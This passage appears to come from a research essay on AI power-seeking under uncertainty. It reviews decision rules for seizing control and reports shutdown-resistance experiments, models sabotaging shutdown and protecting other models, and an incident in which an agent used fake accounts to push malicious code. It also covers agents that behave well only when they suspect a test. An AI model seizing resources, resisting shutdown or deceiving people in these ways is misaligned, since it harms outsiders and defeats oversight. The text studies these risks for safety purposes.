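Either forecast alone would determine the choice, but with both, the choice depends on the agent's decision rule. A permissive rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better on every forecast, so it allows both options. Under a worst-case rule, the agent compares the lowest values, 0.3 for seizing control and 0.4 for refraining, and refrains. Under a best-case rule, it compares the highest values, 0.8 for seizing control and 0.6 for refraining, and seizes control. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, calls the permissive rule "liberal" and contrasts it with a "restrictive" one, which allows an option only if no alternative is better on any forecast. Here the restrictive rule allows neither option, although the agent has to take one.

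Rules that sound equally cautious can also disagree. An agent might try to minimise its greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between what it gets and what the best option would have given it. The greatest possible regret is 0.1 for seizing control, if the alert forecast is right, and 0.2 for refraining, if the lax forecast is right, so this agent seizes control. The worst-case rule doesn't always favour restraint either. If we add a forecast in which people are about to replace the system, and the project has a 0.1 chance if the system refrains and a 0.2 chance if it seizes control, the worst-case rule recommends seizing control. A system that follows this rule could therefore be dangerous to people it suspects of planning to shut it down.

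The rule also affects how much an agent values information. If the system could find out which of the two original forecasts was right without lowering its chance of success, it would seize control if the lax forecast was right and refrain if the alert one was. An agent that gave the forecasts equal weight would raise its expected chance of success from 0.55 to 0.6 by finding out. An agent using the worst-case rule would gain nothing, because its worst case is 0.4 whether or not it finds out.

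Under all these rules, an agent chooses an option that is better than the others on every forecast. Deep uncertainty therefore does little to weaken the value claim, since already having control might well help the project however people behave. It weakens the pursuit claim much more, because trying to gain control is better on some forecasts and worse on others. In such a case, we can use the convergence argument to predict an attempt only if we add a decision rule. Most versions of the argument assume that agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney also assumes this, but is sceptical of the argument that training would weed out agents that choose in other ways.

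### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Philosophers call a similar problem for human beings cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman raised it against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences. MIT's course handout *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out the premises. Many acts affect which people will be born, either directly or through other acts. They therefore have "massive and inscrutable causal ramifications", and the consequences we can foresee are tiny by comparison.

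Greaves accepts this as a point about what actually happens. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That changes which children some of them conceive, and so everything those children go on to do. These unforeseen effects usually don't cancel out, because random sums tend to drift away from zero. If an act has a foreseen benefit of 1 and 10,000 unforeseen effects, each independently +1 or −1, the unforeseen effects typically add up to about 80 in one direction or the other. The act then turns out better than its alternative only about 50.4 percent of the time.

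Its expected value is still higher by exactly 1, because each unforeseen effect is as likely to be good as bad. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that failing to help her would. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it poses no problem for anyone who goes by expected value. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, an online essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, similarly argues that invisible high stakes don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

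This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and a well-known objection is that its answer can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. When a book's cover might be any colour, the chance that it is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if each colour counts separately. The factory system would have the same problem. If it divides the results of attacking its neighbour into success and failure, it gets a one-in-two chance of success, which is enough for it to attack. If it divides them into success, sabotage, stalemate and shutdown, and only success yields any parts, it gets a one-in-four chance and does not attack.

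Greaves replies that this flaw shows only that the principle needs limits. People rely on some version of it when they judge an unfamiliar coin or interpret a medical trial, and it clearly applies when two stories mirror each other exactly. That seems right, but it doesn't help the factory system, because sabotage and success don't mirror each other in this way.

In other cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to expect one act's unforeseen effects to be better than another's, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Inconclusive arguments do not justify giving each side a probability of one half.

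An agent considering a bid for power would face both kinds of cluelessness. The bid would change the weather decades later, but those changes have no systematic connection with making machine parts, so they cancel. The effects of people's reactions do not cancel so neatly. People depend on their machines and are often slow to respond to new dangers, which suggests that a bid might work. But they have also redirected whole economies to fight an enemy, and the agent may need them to run its power stations. Refraining raises hard questions too, such as whether people will replace the agent or a rival will act first, so complex cluelessness is not simply a reason to refrain.

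The seriousness of the problem depends on the agent's goal. Greaves is concerned with everything of value that an act affects, until the end of time. A system that only has to finish a report by Friday can ignore almost all of these effects, but one whose goal is to make as many parts as possible for as long as possible must take many more of them into account. So the results of seeking great power tend to be hardest to judge for the goals it would help most.

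*Clues for consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that Lenman is too pessimistic, because certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences and we can recommend following them. An agent could likewise have good evidence that keeping spare parts and saving money usually help, but a first attempt to take over a society belongs to no such pattern. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, however, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves thinks. If so, an agent might also be clueless about its everyday choices, and cluelessness would give it no special reason to avoid power.

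### Firm beliefs and forced choices

Greaves also considers a sceptical reply from orthodox Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent always has definite credences, or degrees of belief. Such an agent settles on its credences somehow and then maximises expected value as usual. In the invented case, this means giving each forecast a weight. If the lax forecast has weight *w*, seizing control is better when

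0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) > 0.6*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*)

which holds when *w* is more than one third. An agent that gives the forecasts equal weight seizes control. One that gives the lax forecast a weight of a quarter refrains, because seizing control is then worth 0.425 and refraining 0.45.

Greaves allows that this reply may be correct. It gives every agent a definite answer, but two agents with the same evidence may have different credences and so reach different answers. In this example, one agent could attack while another with the same evidence and the same goal did not. The Bayesian reply therefore helps an agent decide but does little to help anyone else predict the decision.

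A further, practical reply is that a trained system will do something regardless of the theory. A language model may never represent its uncertainty as a number or a set of numbers, but its training still disposes it to act in one way or another, even in situations unlike any it has encountered. A rule that merely permits seizing control also provides little safety if the opportunity recurs. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of taking each permitted opportunity, and each choice is independent, it has a 63 percent chance of taking at least one in a hundred.

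Developers might therefore try to train a safer way of breaking ties. A system could carry on as before unless an alternative was better on every forecast. In the invented case, it would not try to gain control, but if it ever did gain control, it might keep it for the same reason. Thorstad suggested in 2024 that an agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability or its square. Suppose refraining is certainly acceptable and has a utility of 0.6, while an attempt to gain control has a utility of 0.8. If the attempt's probability of being acceptable is 0.5, its adjusted utility is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent refrains. But if the agent's estimates range from 0.5 to 0.9, the adjusted utility ranges from 0.4 to 0.72, and the rule doesn't settle which option is better. Thorstad also suggested ignoring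 any act whose probability of being acceptable is below a threshold, which works better with a range of estimates, provided that the agent applies the threshold to its lowest estimate.

### What it takes to promote a goal

The arguments so far concern how an agent should choose when it doesn't know whether power would serve its goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to serve, or "promote", a goal. On a widely held view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. If so, Bostrom's conclusion requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin argues that neither of the main philosophical accounts of promotion supports this.

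On the probability-raising account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than it would be on some baseline. The baseline is hard to choose. Suppose it is doing nothing, and a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't raise the chance of success above the baseline. Sharadin's solution is to compare actions in pairs, so that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative.

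The claim about resources is then incomplete without an alternative for comparison. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but that is dangerous only if those are the agent's only options. Sharadin compares this with a man who would do better to eat people than poison. His neighbours need not worry if he can also buy groceries. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but it doesn't promote every goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin adds that people could make the choice between extreme resources and none rare by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income.

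This is a good objection to anyone who argues only that resources are better than nothing. But an agent that maximises expected utility already compares each action with all the alternatives, so it doesn't need a separate account of promotion. The argument then depends on whether acquiring extreme resources ever has the highest expected utility.

For modest goals, seeking extreme resources will rarely be worth the risk, although the gum example makes this look simpler than it is. In an unpredictable world, extra resources may always help a little. Suppose moderate resources give an agent a 99.9 percent chance of reaching its goal, and extreme ones would give it a 99.99 percent chance. If a failed attempt to get more would ruin the goal, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of failure is below about one in 1,100. Sharadin's conclusion therefore still holds even when extra resources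 would help. The guaranteed income is less reassuring, because it removes the reason to seek more only if the agent trusts people to keep paying.

Sharadin has more difficulty with open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, and makes two replies. The first is that Bostrom has not shown that such goals are common among possible goals. The second, which relies on the gap between the value claim and the pursuit claim, is that seeking extreme resources is harder than seeking moderate ones and can fail in more devastating ways. Both replies are fair, but the second depends on the odds of success. Trying to take every factory in the country was the factory system's best option at a 6 percent chance of success, but not at 2 percent. At 6 percent, then, acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones does serve the system's goal, and that is dangerous. If the system can't tell whether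 its chance is 2 percent or 6 percent, the pursuit claim is true on one of its probability functions and false on another.

The probability-raising account also has difficulty with goals that an agent can never complete, since no action makes completing them more likely. The fit-based account avoids this problem because it counts an action as promoting a goal if the action makes the world more closely match what the goal describes. Counting each grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, even if the agent will never finish. Sharadin argues that resources do not improve the match unless the goal itself involves them. A person who has a million dollars and gains one more is no closer to a world in which they have bought the gum.

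This objection seems to work only if we look at the world immediately after the action. Stopping for fuel doesn't immediately bring a driver closer to a distant city, but it helps the driver get there. If we include what happens later, a world in which the agent acquires machines and uses them to count more sand is a better match than one in which it counts by hand. Sharadin anticipates the reply that resources make success more likely, and answers that it leads back to the probability-raising account and its comparisons. But those comparisons don't rule out danger when the goal is open-ended and the odds are good enough. Sharadin has shown that the danger depends on what the agent wants and what else it could do. This is a serious problem for the claim that almost any goal would be dangerous, but much less of a problem for the claim that some goals developers might plausibly give an AI system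 would be.

### Deciding about AI without knowing the odds

People who build or regulate AI systems also face deep uncertainty about what goals a future system will have, how well a bid for power would work, and how the system would choose if it wasn't sure. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into three groups: the system's capacity to plan in pursuit of goals, the content of its motives, and its overall incentives. It assumes that the system sees a realistic chance of success. It also assumes that the system is at least decently calibrated, meaning roughly that things it considers 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time, which is hard to check for an unprecedented event like a takeover.

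Tarsney would find a 50% chance of power-seeking worrying enough, and thinks that precise probabilities are in a sense beside the point. Gallow puts more weight on research, arguing that the dangers are hard to identify by reasoning alone and that we need "careful empirical work" on what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Thorstad argues that the policy interest in existential risk from AI requires a correspondingly strong argument. As signs of that interest, Thorstad cites an international summit in 2023, more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, and a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024. Experiments could help check the assumptions about design and training that Thorstad thinks such an argument may need, though Thorstad does not explicitly ask for them.

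These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence people need depends on what a precaution costs. Suppose three precautions would each halve the risk of a catastrophe costing 100 units. A precaution costing 0.01 units is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.02 percent, one costing 1 unit if it is above 2 percent, and one costing 20 units only if it is above 40 percent. Tarsney's even odds are odds of power-seeking, and a system that seeks power may not cause a catastrophe. If such a system had between a 0.1 and a 20 percent chance of causing one, the overall risk would be between 0.05 and 10 percent. The 0.01-unit precaution would then be worthwhile across the whole range, and the 20-unit precaution nowhere in it. People would need better evidence, or a rule for choosing without it, only for the 1-unit precaution.

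People can also change the system's odds. If better security reduced the invented system's chance of success after seizing control from 0.8 to 0.5 on the lax forecast, refraining would be better on both forecasts. The system would then refrain under the permissive, worst-case, best-case and regret rules, and under any weighting of the two forecasts. People would not need to know which rule it used, as long as it shared these forecasts and wanted control only for the sake of the project.

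The convergence argument is more useful to such decision-makers as a guide to what to look for than as a source of probabilities. It gives them a reason to test whether a system resists shutdown or gathers resources that its task doesn't require, even if they know little about its goals. But a system may behave well in a test because it expects that seeking power would fail, and it might seek power once its chances improved, even if its goals hadn't changed.

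## What experiments with AI agents show

To show how unpredictability affects shutdown resistance or needless resource gathering, an experiment must change only how predictable the system's surroundings are. Salge and colleagues did this in their simulation of two agents, but they had programmed one of them to seek control, so the result can't show whether agents with other goals would seek it. Recent experiments with language models have mostly changed other things, such as how scarce resources are, how clear the instructions are, or what information the model has about the people its actions affect.

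### Scarcity and danger in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a 30-by-30 grid world. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and died when it ran out. It could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt contained these rules but no goal and no instruction to survive.

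In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the grid held no more. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time.

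These rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

In another test, the agent's instructions were to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the agent had to cross a poison zone described in the prompt as deadly, compliance fell from 100 to 33 percent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

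Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from human writing, and they may be right. But the models' refusal to cross the poison is poor evidence for instrumental convergence, which concerns survival as a means to a goal. In this test survival conflicted with the assigned goal, and an agent that wanted only the treasure would have no reason to stay alive without it.

The experiment also did not vary predictability. An empty grid is harsher than a full one but no harder to predict, and the prompt left little doubt about what the poison would do. The models' answers were partly random, but this made the agents unpredictable, not their environment. When energy was plentiful, most GPT-4o mini agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. If energy had appeared irregularly but at the same average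 rate, a rise in saving would have suggested that the agents were preparing for shortages.

### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown tests. A model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when the prompt had told it to allow the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the far stronger claim that future systems will resist it when doing so would lead to existential catastrophe.

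Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each set of instructions. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. With no advance warning, it complied 7 percent of the time, although many of the other responses were mild, such as trying to hand in its answers early. Compliance rose to 84 percent when the instructions warned of a possible shutdown and told the model to allow it, and to 100 percent when they added that allowing it took priority over everything else.

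The model still complied 100 percent of the time when the DeepMind researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes. Even a thousand episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. Palisade's clearer instructions had reduced resistance without eliminating it, and the DeepMind researchers found that Palisade's wording was less effective in their version of the test too. They concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does, but they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

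A commenter on the post objected that the model had noticed that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and had acted on this. The commenter argued that this is the reasoning the convergence thesis predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweighed it. One of the researchers replied that there is a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown to finish the task at hand, and that this differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might produce. The researcher thought the results fitted the narrow form and gave no evidence of the general tendency.

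The commenter seems right that the narrow form is what matters for the thesis. Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off only because its goal is to play chess. In DeepMind's control experiment, all three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. That is good evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but not against the convergence thesis, which predicts the same result because an agent with nothing left to do has no instrumental reason to stay on.

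None of these changes made the model's world more or less predictable. The model was unsure what its users wanted, which concerns the values in the expected utility formula. Uncertainty about what its actions would do concerns the probabilities. Suppose a system gets 1 point for doing what its users most want and 0 otherwise. It thinks there is a probability *r* that they would rather it finished the task than shut down, and an attempt to avoid shutdown would work with probability *s*. Complying then has an expected score of 1 − *r*, and trying to avoid shutdown has an expected score of *r* × *s*.

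At *r* = 0.6, the system avoids shutdown only if *s* is above two-thirds, so a less predictable world might make it comply by lowering *s*. A clear instruction to allow shutdown brings *r* close to zero, and the system then complies even if avoiding shutdown would be easy. If it is certain that the task comes first (*r* = 1), it resists however small its chance of success, as long as failure carries no extra penalty. The DeepMind researchers in effect changed *r* but not *s*.

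Other tests give conflicting evidence about how much the prompt matters. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models protected *other* models from shutdown without any such prompting. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had previously worked well with. There is no clear way this would help Gemini with its own task, so instrumental reasoning is not the obvious explanation.

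### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well several models could retrieve hidden data from a simulated computer network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI found that a model acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 such actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

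UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no real-world harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

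Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code, with a simulator in place of the internet. They also edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification.

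Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed replay that included all 16 clarifications. Yet when questioned separately, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With an added instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The facts about the maintainer therefore had little effect on its behaviour, while the instruction had a large effect. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people, but Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

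Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. One was that a project containing a file for an AI coding assistant must have an AI maintainer, although many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

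They then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in 1 percent of runs or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated.

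The models' reasons for stopping are the part of this study most relevant to unpredictability. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not carry out an attack, the main reason was a practical obstacle they had met or expected. The other five models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A lower chance of success might therefore restrain the first three models, and a higher one might make them more dangerous. But the researchers did not set the chance of success, and an obstacle can be predictable.

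Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation. Anthropic's newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs.

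Anthropic had already examined four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. In one, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. This is resource acquisition of the kind Omohundro described, though on a tiny scale and only for the assigned task. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four that a model had goals beyond its task.

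Anthropic also replayed that run with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, the model had several times responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work whether it was real or simulated. This reasoning is sound for an agent that cares only about its task, because a step that works under every forecast is acceptable under all the decision rules in the previous section. This sort of uncertainty therefore gives such an agent no reason to hold back.

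Motivated reasoning could also make an unpredictable world less likely to deter a model. If a model's beliefs drift towards whatever allows it to continue, it may overestimate its chances of success, as the factory system did when it attacked its neighbour. But the replays tested beliefs about the target, and it is not yet known whether the same bias affects a model's estimates of its own success.

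### Three explanations and what each predicts

Such conduct may come from instrumental reasoning, in which the model works out that avoiding shutdown or attacking an outsider would help it finish its task. If training rewarded finished tasks, the model may instead be repeating habits that used to earn rewards, without considering whether they make sense now. It may also have misread the task and taken a shutdown notice for part of the puzzle or a stranger for part of the exercise.

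Misreading explains the shutdown test results fairly well. In a third of the episodes in which Gemini did not comply, it considered in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. It did so in 89 percent of the smaller number of episodes in which it failed to comply after a warning. Misreading explains Mythos 5's behavior less well, because a model that had only mistaken a person for a simulation should have stopped once the mistake was corrected. The explicit instruction did stop Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 replays, but that might also happen if the model reasoned instrumentally and gave weight to instructions.

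Järviniemi and colleagues favour a form of the habit explanation. They suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them complete tasks, but they say their evidence is indirect. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of its reinforcement learning, but this reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the training tasks directly reward the bias. The explanations are also compatible, since training might reward a habit of reasoning instrumentally.

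Instrumental reasoning and habit should lead to different behavior in a less predictable world. If a model reasons instrumentally, the effect depends on what has become unpredictable. It should make fewer attempts to gain resources when those attempts become riskier, more when it can't tell what it will need, and about the same number when noise affects every option equally. A model acting out of habit should respond much less to the odds. If persistence nearly always worked in training, the model might keep trying long after it stopped working, and since each failure could trigger another attempt, noise might even increase the number of attempts.

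If the behaviour occurs because the model has misread its task, noise should matter only when it makes the task harder to interpret, for instance when a random fault looks like a deliberate obstacle. In that case, clear instructions should prevent the behaviour however noisy the environment is.

A single incident can't show which of these explanations is right. In a case Anthropic (2026) describes, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to reverse the decision. It may have calculated that pressure would work, or it may have learned to persist and done so when it met an unexpected refusal. To tell which, researchers would have to run the same situation many times, varying the odds that pressure would work.

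### A test that varies predictability

Such a test could take place entirely in simulation. Suppose an agent runs ten machines, and exactly one of them will break down during each run. Each machine needs a different spare part, and the run fails if the agent doesn't have the right one. Before starting, the agent can take parts from a store that belongs to another project, but it can't go back later. The agent earns 1 point for a completed run and loses 0.005 points for each part it takes. The instructions are unclear about whether it may use the store.

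In the predictable version, the agent knows which machine will break, so the best plan is to take one part. In another version, each machine is equally likely to break, so every extra part raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and the best plan is to take all ten. The number of breakdowns is the same in both versions, so any difference must come from predictability, not the difficulty of the job.

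A further version makes the taking itself unpredictable. Each part the agent takes carries a separate 20 percent chance that somebody notices and ends the run. If it takes *k* parts, it succeeds with probability

0.8ᵏ × *k*/10

This is highest, at about 16 percent, with four or five parts, and four is the better choice because each part has a small cost.

| Version | Instrumental reasoning | Habit | Misreading |
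|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows which machine will break | 1 part | usual number | depends on wording |
| Any machine may break | 10 parts | about the same | about the same |
| Any machine may break, and taking parts is risky | 4 parts | about the same | about the same |

The experimenters would repeat all three versions with instructions that clearly forbid using the store. If the behaviour came from misreading, it should disappear, but it might also disappear in a model that reasons instrumentally and obeys clear prohibitions. The best evidence for instrumental reasoning is therefore the pattern of 1, 10 and 4 under the unclear instructions. To test for habit, the experimenters could train two copies of a model, one in a world where taking extra parts usually earned a reward and one where it did not, and then give both the same new odds. If the copies still behaved differently after learning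 those odds, habit would be the more likely explanation.

Six runs of each version would be far too few. The experimenters would need about 93 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent in the share of runs where the agent takes more than one part. They would also need to record how often the agent suspects it is being tested, because an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might take nothing in any version.

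They would also have to check that the agent had understood the odds. Asking the agent is not enough, because Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about the maintainer and then acted as if it were false. A better check would be to offer the agent harmless choices that depend on the same odds, such as which of its own machines to inspect first. If the agent inspected the right machine but took the same number of parts in every version, it would have understood the odds but not used them to decide how much to take.
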